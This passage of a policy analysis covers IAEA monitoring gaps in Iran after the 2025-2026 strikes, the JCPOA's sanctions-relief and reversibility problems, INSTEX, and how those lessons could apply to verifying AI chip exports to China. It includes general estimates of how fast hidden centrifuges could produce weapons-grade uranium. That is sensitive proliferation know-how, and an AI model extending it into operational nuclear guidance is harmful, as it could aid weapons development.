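| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg | 265 kg |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 percent uranium, and the other 8 kg is an estimate. The full stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten, the number Grossi has given. The agency's standard is to check such material every month, but no inspector has seen this stock for more than 17 months.

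The agency has inspected only Bushehr since the war began on 28 February 2026, most recently from 12 to 15 September. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent and is the least worrying of Iran's important sites. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) says that Bushehr is the only facility inspected since June 2025, but the agency's February 2026 report shows that it inspected others between that June and the war.

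The fourth enrichment plant has become a larger concern. According to the November report, the Agency does not know the exact location of the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. It also does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and the Institute for Science and International Security reached the same conclusion in 2025. Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in those tunnels, and satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance.

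Iran says the plant was attacked but has not said whether there was uranium inside. In February the IAEA offered to start by examining the plant's design at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation, so that nobody would have to enter a bombed site. Iran has still not shown the IAEA the design. If Iran had been applying Modified Code 3.1, it would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it.

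FDD, which had opposed the deal, noted in June 2026 that there was no public evidence of enrichment resuming at the declared plants since the 2025 strikes (FDD, 2026). This is only partly reassuring, because satellites cannot show what is happening underground and a secret plant would be at a different site.

Iran has set several conditions for readmitting inspectors:

- In February 2026 it told the IAEA that removing the threat of attack would make further cooperation possible.
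- In August its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, demanded an approved procedure for inspecting sites damaged in wartime, according to PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).
- In November it refused even to discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities. Grossi said it was now linking the inspectors' return to a wider agreement (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026)).
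- On 29 November Eslami ruled out inspections as long as the agency refused to condemn the American and Israeli strikes, as PressTV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) reported.

Grossi had told the board on the first day of the 2025 strikes that nuclear facilities "must never be attacked", but Eslami wants the strikes themselves condemned. In February, the IAEA responded to Iran's condition about threats by saying that Iran cannot make its safeguards obligations depend on it. At the 19 November board meeting, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out.

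In September the same governments had asked the board to report Iran's noncompliance to the Security Council, a step it had put off at five meetings since June 2025 (UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)). After the board first referred Iran to the Council, in 2006, the Council adopted six resolutions. A second referral could add less, because those resolutions are either already back in force or, according to Russia and China, no longer valid.

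### Why the gap cannot simply be closed

If Iran readmitted inspectors tomorrow, they could measure any uranium it showed them and compare the total with the figures from June 2025. Suppose Iran showed them 300 kg of the 60 percent uranium and said the other 141 kg lay under a collapsed tunnel, so that someone would have to dig to check. If Iran instead said that bombs had burst the cylinders, there might be nothing to weigh, because uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and scatters as dust and fumes. Inspectors would then have to decide whether to believe a claim that Iran would probably also make if it had hidden the uranium.

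Inspectors would not even have a starting figure for centrifuges. After February 2021 they could still see the machines Iran installed at declared plants, but only Iran knew how many its workshops had made. A new count would not reveal any centrifuges Iran had hidden.

The bombing made this harder. Iran had roughly 20,000 centrifuges installed at its declared sites in June 2025, according to Schiff, and many are probably now wreckage. If inspectors found the remains of 17,000, they could not tell whether the other 3,000 had been crushed beyond recognition or removed before the bombing.

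Paper records and witnesses could help, but Schiff points out that the strikes probably destroyed some of the records, assassins have killed key scientists, and Iran probably let only a few specialists see the whole programme. Even a government that wanted to give a full account might not be able to. The IAEA has described some of the gaps, including the one in centrifuge production, as "not possible to restore".

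### What 1,300 missing centrifuges could do

In an estimate that Schiff quotes, Iran Watch assumed that Iran's workshops had secretly made 10 percent more centrifuges than Iran installed at its declared plants from February 2021 to May 2025. Iran would then have more than 1,300 advanced centrifuges that nobody had counted, on top of the roughly 13,000 that the estimate implies it installed. Iran Watch did not find that Iran had hidden any, but inspectors cannot rule it out, and 1,300 is more than the 1,044 centrifuges that the deal left at Fordow.

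The danger from such a plant depends heavily on the uranium it starts with. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. An IR-6, one of Iran's better centrifuges, can perhaps do five a year, so 1,300 of them could do about 18 a day. The table shows how long they would take to produce 25 kg of uranium-235 in weapons-grade form.

| Starting material | Work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
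| 60 percent uranium | About 60 units | 3 to 4 days |
| 5 percent uranium | About 1,200 units | About 10 weeks |
| Natural uranium | About 5,400 units | About 10 months |

The calculation assumes waste at 20, 0.7 and 0.3 percent respectively. Converting the whole 60 percent stock would take about a month, close to Schiff's estimate of "under a month" for a plant with enough IR-6 machines. These times are for a finished plant under ideal conditions. Many of Iran's advanced centrifuges are slower models, and Schiff expects that building cascades and power and cooling systems in wartime would add considerable delay.

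Iran may have built the plant before the war, which would be more worrying. Schiff and others point to Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that lies deeper than Fordow. Construction there began in 2020 and has continued, and IAEA inspectors have never been inside. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association sees "a real risk" that Iran has moved centrifuges to an undeclared site (Defense One (2026)).

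### Rebuilding a baseline

Under any new agreement, inspectors would need a baseline, an agreed account of what Iran has, to tell whether anything had gone missing. The IAEA is asking only that Iran report on the bombed plants and their uranium, as the safeguards agreement already requires, and then discuss how inspectors can check the report. In November it encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return.

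Schiff wants the United States to obtain three things:

- Iran would declare the centrifuges it has made and moved since February 2021, and any enrichment plants it has not reported. Inspectors would visit the workshops at Karaj, Isfahan and Natanz, examine purchase records, interview staff, and count and tag the surviving rotors, bellows and machines for making them.
- Iran would declare where its uranium has gone since June 2025, including the 5 and 20 percent material. Inspectors would examine storage sites and transport records, and a third country would excavate what the strikes had buried.
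- Iran would grant access beyond what the Additional Protocol provides, starting with a list of named sites, and return to Modified Code 3.1. It would receive the main sanctions relief only as it carried out these steps.

The first declaration would probably be incomplete, as Schiff concedes. It would still be useful, because inspectors could check it against purchase records and satellite images, and finding a single undeclared centrifuge later would show that it was false. The procurement channel's files could help a little with imported parts, although they have no record of parts bought through smugglers. The work would also cost far more than inspections in Iran did before the deal.

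The plan's main difficulty is its timing. Schiff wrote in early July, when 60 days of negotiations seemed to lie ahead, and wanted Iran to agree to the plan before they ended. Iran would have to tell an agency whose board includes the United States where to find whatever had survived the bombing, while American forces were still striking the country. Starting with the uranium may be more realistic than starting with a full inventory of centrifuges. The memorandum's provision for diluting the stockpile fits that order.

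By the calculation above, if Iran diluted all its 60 percent uranium but kept its 5 percent stock, a hidden plant would need about ten weeks instead of days to reach its first bomb. The 5 percent stock may contain more uranium-235 than the 60 percent material. If Iran diluted or exported that stock too, the same 1,300 centrifuges would need most of a year and a secret supply of uranium hexafluoride, even if inspectors never found them.

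## What each side could check about the other

Under the 2026 memorandum, Iran would have diluted uranium that inspectors can weigh, and the United States would have ended its sanctions. The 2015 deal was a similar exchange. IAEA inspectors measured Iran's uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but nobody was assigned to check whether the sanctions relief was reaching Iran.

### How Iran could complain about sanctions

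Iran could easily check whether the other parties had changed their laws, because the European Union and the United States publish them. It was much harder to tell whether the changes had worked, such as whether a German bank would now accept a payment from Tehran. The other parties had promised to lift a list of sanctions and to avoid policies meant to harm normal trade with Iran, but they had not promised any particular amount of trade.

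The deal created a working group for Iran's complaints about sanctions relief. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Practical Arrangements for the Working Group on Implementation of Sanctions Lifting* (2016) set out the group's rules three months after the deal took effect. If Iran believed that a remaining nuclear-related sanction was blocking the promised relief, it notified the EU's coordinator, who had one working day to pass the complaint to the government concerned. That government and Iran then had 30 working days to settle the matter. If they failed, the working group had another 30 working days, after which any party could take the complaint to the Joint Commission.

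A complaint could therefore take about 12 weeks just to reach the Joint Commission, where the government Iran was complaining about could block a decision. Disputes over inspectors' access had to be settled within 24 days, and Iran had no veto. The working group's rules did not provide for independent measurement or penalties, so Iran's only real answer was still to stop complying.

The rules also covered only official measures, so if a bank turned away an Iranian customer out of caution, neither the bank nor its government had broken the deal.

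Negotiators would have struggled to do much better. Governments cannot order private banks to take on customers, and the banks were reluctant partly because Iran's controls on money laundering were weak. But the negotiators could have agreed on a few indicators, such as oil sales or the number of banks handling Iranian payments, and appointed someone to report on them every quarter, as the IAEA did on uranium.

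### The relief that arrived in 2016 and 2017

Iran's oil exports recovered quickly. According to OPEC's annual statistics, Iran exported about 1.1 million barrels of crude a day in 2015 and 2.1 million in 2017. The International Monetary Fund estimated that the economy grew by more than 12 percent in the year to March 2017. Nearly all of this growth came from oil, and the rest of the economy grew by about 3 percent.

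Banking recovered far less. The United States had lifted its secondary sanctions but kept its own embargo, so American banks still could not process dollar payments for Iran. Large European banks feared a penalty like the almost $9 billion that BNP Paribas had paid in 2014 for breaking American sanctions on Iran and other countries. In May 2016 the US secretary of state, John Kerry, met European bankers in London to assure them that legitimate business with Iran was allowed. HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, who had previously run sanctions policy at the US Treasury, replied publicly that the bank did not intend to do any new business there.

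Large contracts were slow to produce results. Iran's national airline ordered 100 aircraft from Airbus and 80 from Boeing in December 2016. It had received three from Airbus and none from Boeing when the United States revoked the licences in 2018. The French oil company Total signed a 20-year contract in July 2017 to develop a gas field, and gave it up about a year later.

Iran thus received much of the relief that depended on selling oil but little of the relief that depended on banks and long-term investors. Iranian officials complained as early as spring 2016 that they had gained almost nothing, a claim the oil figures contradict. American officials could truthfully say that they had lifted every sanction on the list. The two governments had no agreed measure of relief, so neither had to accept the other's account.

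### What INSTEX achieved

When the United States left the deal, the Europeans promised to keep trade with Iran going. In January 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a company called INSTEX (Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges) to let businesses trade without sending money between Europe and Iran, since such payments could fall under American sanctions. Seven more European governments later took shares in the company.

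Suppose an Iranian hospital buys European medicine and a European grocer buys Iranian pistachios. The grocer pays INSTEX, which passes the euros to the medicine's manufacturer. The hospital pays INSTEX's Iranian partner company, which passes the rials to the pistachio exporter. Both sales are settled without any payment crossing a border.

This works only if trade is roughly balanced. If Iranians want €100 million of European goods and Europeans want €20 million of Iranian goods, INSTEX has enough euros to pay for only a fifth of the European goods. Oil sales would have closed the gap, but European purchases ended in May 2019, when the United States cancelled a set of waivers, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*.

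INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of blood treatment medicine worth about €500,000. At $50 a barrel, Iran's oil exports in 2017 earned that much in less than ten minutes. The three governments announced the sale in the UK government's *INSTEX successfully concludes first transaction* (2020) and said more would follow. None did, and in March 2023 the shareholders voted to dissolve the company.

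The three governments blamed Iran, which they said had blocked every later proposal for political reasons despite strong demand from European exporters (UK government, *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX*, 2023). Bourse & Bazaar, whose writer had helped propose the scheme in 2018, mostly blames the Europeans. By its account, junior diplomats ran INSTEX at first, finance ministries and central banks were reluctant to help, and nobody gave INSTEX the euros to cover the trade gap. A plan to turn it into a state-owned bank stalled in early 2022.

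Both accounts may be accurate, since Iran had little reason to cooperate with a scheme that could not handle oil. But even with full Iranian cooperation, INSTEX without oil revenue or a supply of euros would have remained too small to replace the relief Iran had lost.

### Which steps each side could take back

Iran carried out several of its main commitments before it received the main relief, and some of them were hard to undo.

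| Step | What it took to reverse |
|---|---|
| Iran ships about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia | Enriching natural uranium again, over months and years |
| Iran fills the openings of the Arak reactor's core vessel with concrete | Building a new core vessel |
| Iran puts thousands of centrifuges into storage | Reinstalling them, or building better ones |
| Iran accepts extra inspections | An order to stop them |
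| The United States waives its sanctions | The president's decision not to renew the waivers |
| The European Union lifts its sanctions | A unanimous decision by its member governments |
| The Security Council ends its sanctions | A complaint by one party and about 30 days |

American presidents had to renew the main waivers every 120 or 180 days, depending on the law, so a company considering a 20-year investment had to rely on permission that might not last six months. President Trump renewed the waivers in January 2018, warned that it was the last time, and in May announced that the sanctions would return. Foreign companies had 90 or 180 days to wind up their business. The waivers for foreign work at Iran's nuclear sites were even less secure. Lincy and Mairson noted in 2019 that the United States could revoke them at any time, and that some members of Congress were already pressing it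 to do so.

Iran's steps were less permanent than they looked. In January 2019 its nuclear chief, Salehi, said on television that Iran had quietly bought spare tubes for the Arak reactor before it filled the old ones. Iran had also kept its engineers and their skills, and nobody could take back the money it had earned while sanctions were lifted.

Iran's breaches after 2019 gave its scientists experience with advanced centrifuges. Hinderstein points out that neither an agreement nor a bombing can destroy what they have learned. The United States could have restored its waivers in a day, but Iran could not have given up that knowledge, so a return to the 2015 terms would have been worth less to the United States with every year that passed.

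### How long relief has to last

A small calculation can show why reversibility matters. The numbers are invented. Suppose that complying costs Iran 30 units at the start, in uranium it ships out and equipment it disables. Relief is then worth 10 units a year for up to ten years. Iran is sure of the first year, and after each year there is a chance p that relief continues for another. Once it stops, it does not return. The relief that Iran can expect is:

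10 × (1 + p + p² + … + p⁹)

For this to reach 30, p must be about 0.67, so relief needs at least a two-in-three chance of surviving each year. The threshold depends heavily on the initial cost:

| Cost at the start, in years of relief | Lowest yearly chance of relief continuing at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50 percent |
| 3 | 67 percent |
| 5 | 83 percent |
| 8 | 95 percent |

American sanctions relief began in January 2016 and had ended by November 2018. If what Iran gave up under the deal was worth three years of relief, it would have ended up slightly worse off than if it had refused.

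Suppose Iran gives up its 30 units in three yearly steps of 10, each matched by a year of relief, and can stop when the relief stops. It then cannot lose, however low p is. This is the case for starting with small, reversible steps, as the parties did in the interim agreement of 2013 and as Hinderstein recommended for new talks. The disadvantage for the other side is that Iran would keep more of its uranium and centrifuges for longer.

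Unreliable relief also makes secret cheating more attractive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a bargain in which one state rewards another for not arming. The deal can hold only if the second state's expected loss from cheating, which is the reward multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is at least as large as its expected gain from arming in secret. Suppose the reward is worth 10, the expected gain from cheating is worth 4, and inspectors have an even chance of catching a cheat. The expected loss is 5, so the state complies. If the reward has only a 60 percent chance of lasting even when the state complies, the expected loss falls to 3 and the state does better by cheating. It would comply again if inspectors could catch two cheats in three, or if the reward had an 80 percent chance of lasting.

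This leaves out national pride, domestic politics and the threat of attack, which all mattered in Iran. But it suggests that the powers could have improved compliance by making sanctions relief more secure as well as by tightening inspections.

### The fear that inspection helps an attacker

Monitoring can also make a state less secure. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspected state has to reveal enough to show that it is not cheating, and in doing so it may expose where its weapons are, how well it defends them and who its key people are. If that information would help an enemy too much, no level of inspection can satisfy both sides.

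Their first example is Iraq after the Gulf War. They conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. The suspicion had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspection teams to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications. Iraq's obstruction sustained the belief that it still had banned weapons, and so contributed to the 2003 war.

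In 2016 the conflict between transparency and security was fairly mild at Iran's declared plants. The locations of Natanz and Fordow were already known, so inspectors counting centrifuges there revealed little that an air force could not learn from satellites. The conflict was sharper at military bases, which helps explain why Revolutionary Guards officers ruled out inspections there. After the 2025 bombing it became severe for the uranium too, because inspectors need to know where the surviving material is, which is also what an attacker would most want to know.

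### Iran's complaints and the evidence for them

Iran had voiced suspicions about the agency's equipment before. After saboteurs attacked the centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021, Iran removed the agency's four cameras and investigated whether the attackers had used them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*. Grossi called the idea "absurd" and said nobody could tamper with the cameras, according to the Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. That December, Iran agreed to new cameras on condition that it could first run its own security check on them, SpaceWar reported. No public evidence supports the accusation. The recordings had also stayed in Iran since February 2021, so an attacker would have had difficulty using them.

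The accusations grew more serious in 2025. Shortly before the June war, Iran published documents that it said came from a large haul of Israeli secrets. Unnamed sources told the Iranian news agency Fars that Iran's confidential letters to the IAEA had reached Israel, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. The Jerusalem Post saw the release as an attempt to discredit Grossi before the agency's board voted on Iran. In July, according to *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths* (Singh, 2025), an Iranian consul general, Hassan Mohseni Fard, alleged that IAEA staff had leaked the addresses of 16 scientists and researchers whom Israel killed.

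Iran made a different complaint in its formal letters. Eslami, its nuclear chief, wrote to Grossi four times during the bombing, and the IAEA circulated the letters in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). He accused Grossi of ignoring warnings and of "a kind of consent" to the attacks by failing to condemn them. He did not allege in any of the four letters that inspectors had passed on information, though the letters would have been an obvious place to mention proof if Iran had it. Grossi replied that his warnings about the programme "could never be conceived as a justification" for war (Stickings, 2025).

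On 6 November 2026 the United States gave Iran a stronger argument by offering up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel, "such as those in the scientific community". Al-Monitor's *US offers $20 mn reward for info on 'Iran's nuclear program'* (2026) reported that the reward comes from a State Department programme but was announced by US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the region.

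Four days later, Araghchi wrote to Grossi and the UN, asking them to condemn the offer "explicitly and unequivocally", according to The New Indian Express' *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' USD 20 million reward for nuclear info* (2026). He warned that it could endanger nuclear staff and weaken confidence in safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Iran Asks U.N. and IAEA to Condemn U.S. Nuclear Reward Offer* (2026). Iran also told the agency that nobody must disclose, misuse or exploit information about its programme. The agency noted this concern in its report of 13 November, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). The article mentions no direct answer, only the agency's general call for steps to bring inspectors back. Two days later, Iran's foreign ministry complained that the agency had still not named the attacks as the main cause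 of the disruption, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

There is no public proof that inspectors gave Israel or the United States targets or addresses. Both countries had other sources, including satellites and the agents who stole the archive in 2018. But the agency's confidential reports leak. Journalists saw the 13 November report the day it went to member states, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* quotes an Iranian ambassador who traced such disputes back more than two decades. Many governments receive these reports, so a leak does not have to come from the agency's staff, and totals of enriched uranium do not help anyone locate a target. Still, Iran can reasonably doubt that a more sensitive document would stay secret.

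Even if no inspector or Iranian engineer ever responds to the reward, it gives Iran more reason to regard every interview as a risk, because an inspector may now know something worth $20 million to the United States. Some American proposals would increase this fear. The Washington Institute's *What Nuclear Restrictions Would Be Required for a Viable Iran-Israel Ceasefire?*, written during the 2025 war, calls for Iran to identify its technical staff so that others can interview and track them. Inspectors have good reasons to want such a list, but Israel was killing Iranian nuclear scientists at the time.

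The agency could reduce the risk by keeping details of locations and people in Vienna and not sharing them with its board, and by letting Iran check the agency's equipment, as it did after Karaj. It cannot stop a member state from offering rewards or dropping bombs.

### Sound verification and failed politics

Defenders of the deal argue that it did what it was designed to do until an American president abandoned it. Inspectors repeatedly found Iran within its main limits. The Trump administration twice certified Iran's compliance to Congress in 2017. It refused to do so again that October, saying that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. Iran began to exceed the limits a year after the United States left, and it announced its breaches in advance.

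Critics of Iran and of the IAEA accept much of this record. The Washington Institute calls Iran's general history of compliance "woeful", but concedes that the period when the United States belonged to the deal was a clear exception. Eslami, who has attacked the IAEA, cites its reports as proof that Iran kept its word, according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility*.

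The inspection record is strong for declared plants and much weaker elsewhere. Inspectors never used the deal's own procedure to seek access to a military site, and they did not know about the uranium at Turquzabad. The deal also worked well for less than two and a half of the 15 years its main limits were meant to last. Iran was selling more oil every year during that time, so the period shows little about how it would have behaved later, with fewer limits and less to gain. Politics doesn't fully excuse the negotiators either, because a 15-year agreement between rivals has to survive several elections.

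### Terms that were too weak

Opponents of the deal reply that it was bound to fail because it only postponed the problem. After the main limits ended in January 2031, Iran could lawfully have built an industry large enough to produce the material for a bomb within days. President Obama accepted part of this argument in April 2015, when he told National Public Radio that breakout time, the time needed to produce that material, could shrink almost to zero by years 13 to 15 of the deal. The deal also left out missiles and gave Iran weeks to prepare for a contested inspection.

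In the Washington Institute article, Richard Nephew, a former US deputy special envoy for Iran, and the analyst Patrick Clawson call for Iran to give up enrichment and accept enhanced inspections permanently. They draw on earlier cases. Germany broke the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles, and French inspectors hesitated to say so for fear of a crisis. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite a treaty banning it. South Africa, Brazil and Argentina gave up their nuclear programmes because their governments had decided they were better off without them. If Iran had made no such decision, it might have waited for the deal's limits to end.

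Supporters of the expiry dates answered that Iran would not have signed without them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no limit on other states' enrichment, and Iran wanted eventually to be treated like them. Some obligations had no end date, including the ban on weapons research in Section T. The powers would also have had until 2031 to negotiate a successor agreement, with inspectors in the country. However, snapback would have expired in October 2025, more than five years before the enrichment limits, which weakens this defence.

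The expiry dates mattered to the American decision to leave. In early 2018 American and European officials tried to agree on a supplement to the deal, and by most accounts the dates were the hardest issue. But no limit had expired when the United States left, so the dates cannot explain any Iranian breach. Later dates probably would not have kept the United States in, either. Two weeks after the withdrawal, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed 12 demands, including an end to all enrichment and the departure of Iranian forces from Syria.

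The policy that replaced the deal is evidence against this explanation too. The United States hoped that sanctions would produce stricter terms, but they did not. By April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, nearly ten years before the limit of 3.67 percent was due to end. This shows that leaving the deal brought on the danger critics had expected from staying in it, though it doesn't prove that the deal would have worked after 2031.

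### Too small a cost of leaving

A different explanation is that Iran had more to lose by leaving than the United States did. If Iran had left in 2017, it would have faced the return of UN, European and American sanctions. The United States could leave without losing trade, uranium or any legal right outside the deal. Iran could respond only by breaking its own limits, which also harmed the Europeans, who had stayed. The Europeans tried to compensate Iran but managed only one sale of medicine.

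Iran drew this lesson itself, and in the 2021 and 2022 talks on reviving the deal it asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave. The Biden administration replied that it could not bind its successors. The 2026 memorandum had the same weakness, since Trump signed it and three weeks later declared it over.

However, the United States did lose its vote on sales and on access to suspect sites when it left, and in 2020 nearly the whole Security Council refused to let it use snapback. Those losses did not deter the Trump administration, which placed little value on the deal. A penalty works only if the party facing it cares about what it would lose, and nobody has proposed one that both Congress and a hostile president would respect. Iran's behaviour also fits this explanation poorly, because Iran kept to the limits for about eight months after American sanctions had returned instead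 of stopping as soon as it lost the relief.

The order of events still favours this explanation over the one about weak terms. The United States, which had the least to lose, left first, while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. This explanation also accounts for why a single election was enough to break the deal, which the defenders' account does not. The weak terms help to explain why an American president wanted to leave, but he could do so easily because the United States had little to lose. Even so, having more to lose might only have delayed the break if the two governments could not agree on what Iran should be allowed to do after 2031.

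## Applying the case to agreements on AI computing power

The United States restricts China's purchases of AI chips much as the Security Council restricted Iran's purchases of centrifuge parts before 2015. American officials alone decide which sales to allow, exporters must comply, and the Chinese government has no say. But these controls are American law, so the United States could give them up in a bargain without the Council's approval. A deal modeled on Iran's would let China buy chips legally and take part in the decisions, and would give the United States a way to check what happened to the chips.

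### The rules on sales to China in late 2026

For years the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses chip exports, applied a presumption of refusal to any sale of an advanced AI chip to China. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which officials now consider case by case. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, and the limit is 21,000. Chips above the limit still face the presumption of refusal.

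To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify that:

- China and Macau will receive no more than half as many units of the product as customers in the United States
- the sale will not delay any American order or use up factory capacity that American customers need
- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test a sample of the chips before they leave the country
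- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely

The exporter must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

A Chinese company can use an advanced chip without importing it by renting one in a Malaysian data centre. American rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, but it was less clear whether they covered renting chips in someone else's data centre. BIS issued a further rule in November to stop companies getting round the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026).

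*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the November rule. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance (about 760 H200s) to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Those already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

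Few of the AI chips that the United States has licensed for sale to China have been delivered. From December 2025 to May 2026 it approved the sale of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). China also required import licences, which it granted case by case. In August it let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of the chips the United States had approved for each company had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By mid-November Nvidia had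 stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

So a sale already needs the consent of both governments, though they have no joint body for discussing it. The figures also show a problem that arose with Iran, where lifting sanctions on paper did not guarantee trade. If the United States offered chips in return for inspections, the two sides would need to agree whether to count licences or deliveries.

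### Turning today's controls into agreed ones

For each control, negotiators could ask four questions that mattered in Iran. The table shows the current position and what an agreed version might change.

| Tool | Who decides now | Who sees the data now | What the buyer could gain | What would remain if one side left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | US agencies | US agencies and Congress | A seat in the review and steadier deliveries | The chips already delivered |
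| Lists of barred buyers | US agencies | The names are public, the evidence mostly is not | Removal from the list | Nothing, since the US could relist a company at once |
| End-use checks | The US asks and the host government allows | US officials | Sales that the US would otherwise refuse | Old inspection reports |
| Smuggling investigations | Each country's authorities | Investigators | Less suspicion of honest buyers | The investigations |
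| Location reporting | The US, if Congress requires it | Whoever runs the servers | Fewer visits | Whatever the owner did not switch off |

The last column differs from Iran's experience in that the United States could take back sanctions relief in a few months, but it cannot take back a chip that is running in Shenzhen. A buyer who receives chips in return for inspections could end the inspections and keep the chips. A seller would therefore want to deliver in instalments, each after a successful check. The chips lose value as newer ones appear, which gives the buyer some reason to stay in the agreement for the next instalment.

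Parties to the Iran deal kept the details of proposed sales secret for a decade, but a Chinese company could not count on the United States to do the same unless Congress changed the law. On 19 November the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his powers under American export law to publish information from the AI chip licence applications (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)).

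Lists of barred buyers were useful in bargaining in 2015, when the Council removed 36 names. In September 2025 the United States extended its own restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. Two months later, during a trade truce with China, it suspended the extension for a year, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) records. A control given up for trade concessions can't also be exchanged for inspections. Huawei, which makes China's best-known AI chips, has been on the US list since 2019. If an agreement needed Huawei to declare its output, China would probably ask for its removal, much as Iran's atomic energy organisation came off the UN list before it began signing import certificates.

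End-use checks are the closest thing to inspection that now exists. American officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods are there, but in China they can do so only if the government cooperates. In October 2022 the Commerce Department set a timetable for responding to refusals. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, the United States can put the buyer on a warning list, and after another 60 days on the list of barred buyers. This timetable resembles the 24-day procedure for suspect sites in Iran, but the United States alone judges the refusal, and the penalty falls on a company that may have been willing to allow the check.

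Smuggling cases show what happens without routine checks. The company Megaspeed reportedly arranged $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). House Democrats want records that would show whether officials mishandled the investigation (EconoTimes (2026), *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*). The allegation that chips went to China is unproven, like the one about aluminium shipments to Iran, but it should be easier to settle because chips have serial numbers that someone could read at the data centre.

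Location reporting would make some of those visits unnecessary. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require it for exported AI chips. In one method, several servers send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within two milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 200 km away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, and the chip's owner could only add to that delay.

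The method's weak point is the secret key that proves which chip is answering. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, warns in *Summary: Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements about AI Development* (2026) that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from today's chips. Another machine near Singapore could then use the key to answer as the missing chip.

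China also has reasons to distrust the idea. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking functions and "backdoors" in an earlier chip. Nvidia denied having built them. If an American company ran the servers, the United States would get a continuously updated map of China's data centres. A jointly run system might be more acceptable to China, especially if it could examine the software first, as Iran insisted on doing with the IAEA's replacement cameras at Karaj.

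### A procurement channel for AI chips

A working group modelled on the one in the Iran deal could include the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China would not accept it as a member. The exporting state would submit each proposed sale, naming the chips, the buyer, the data centre and the intended use. The Iran channel's other rules would apply unchanged, so one objection would block a sale.

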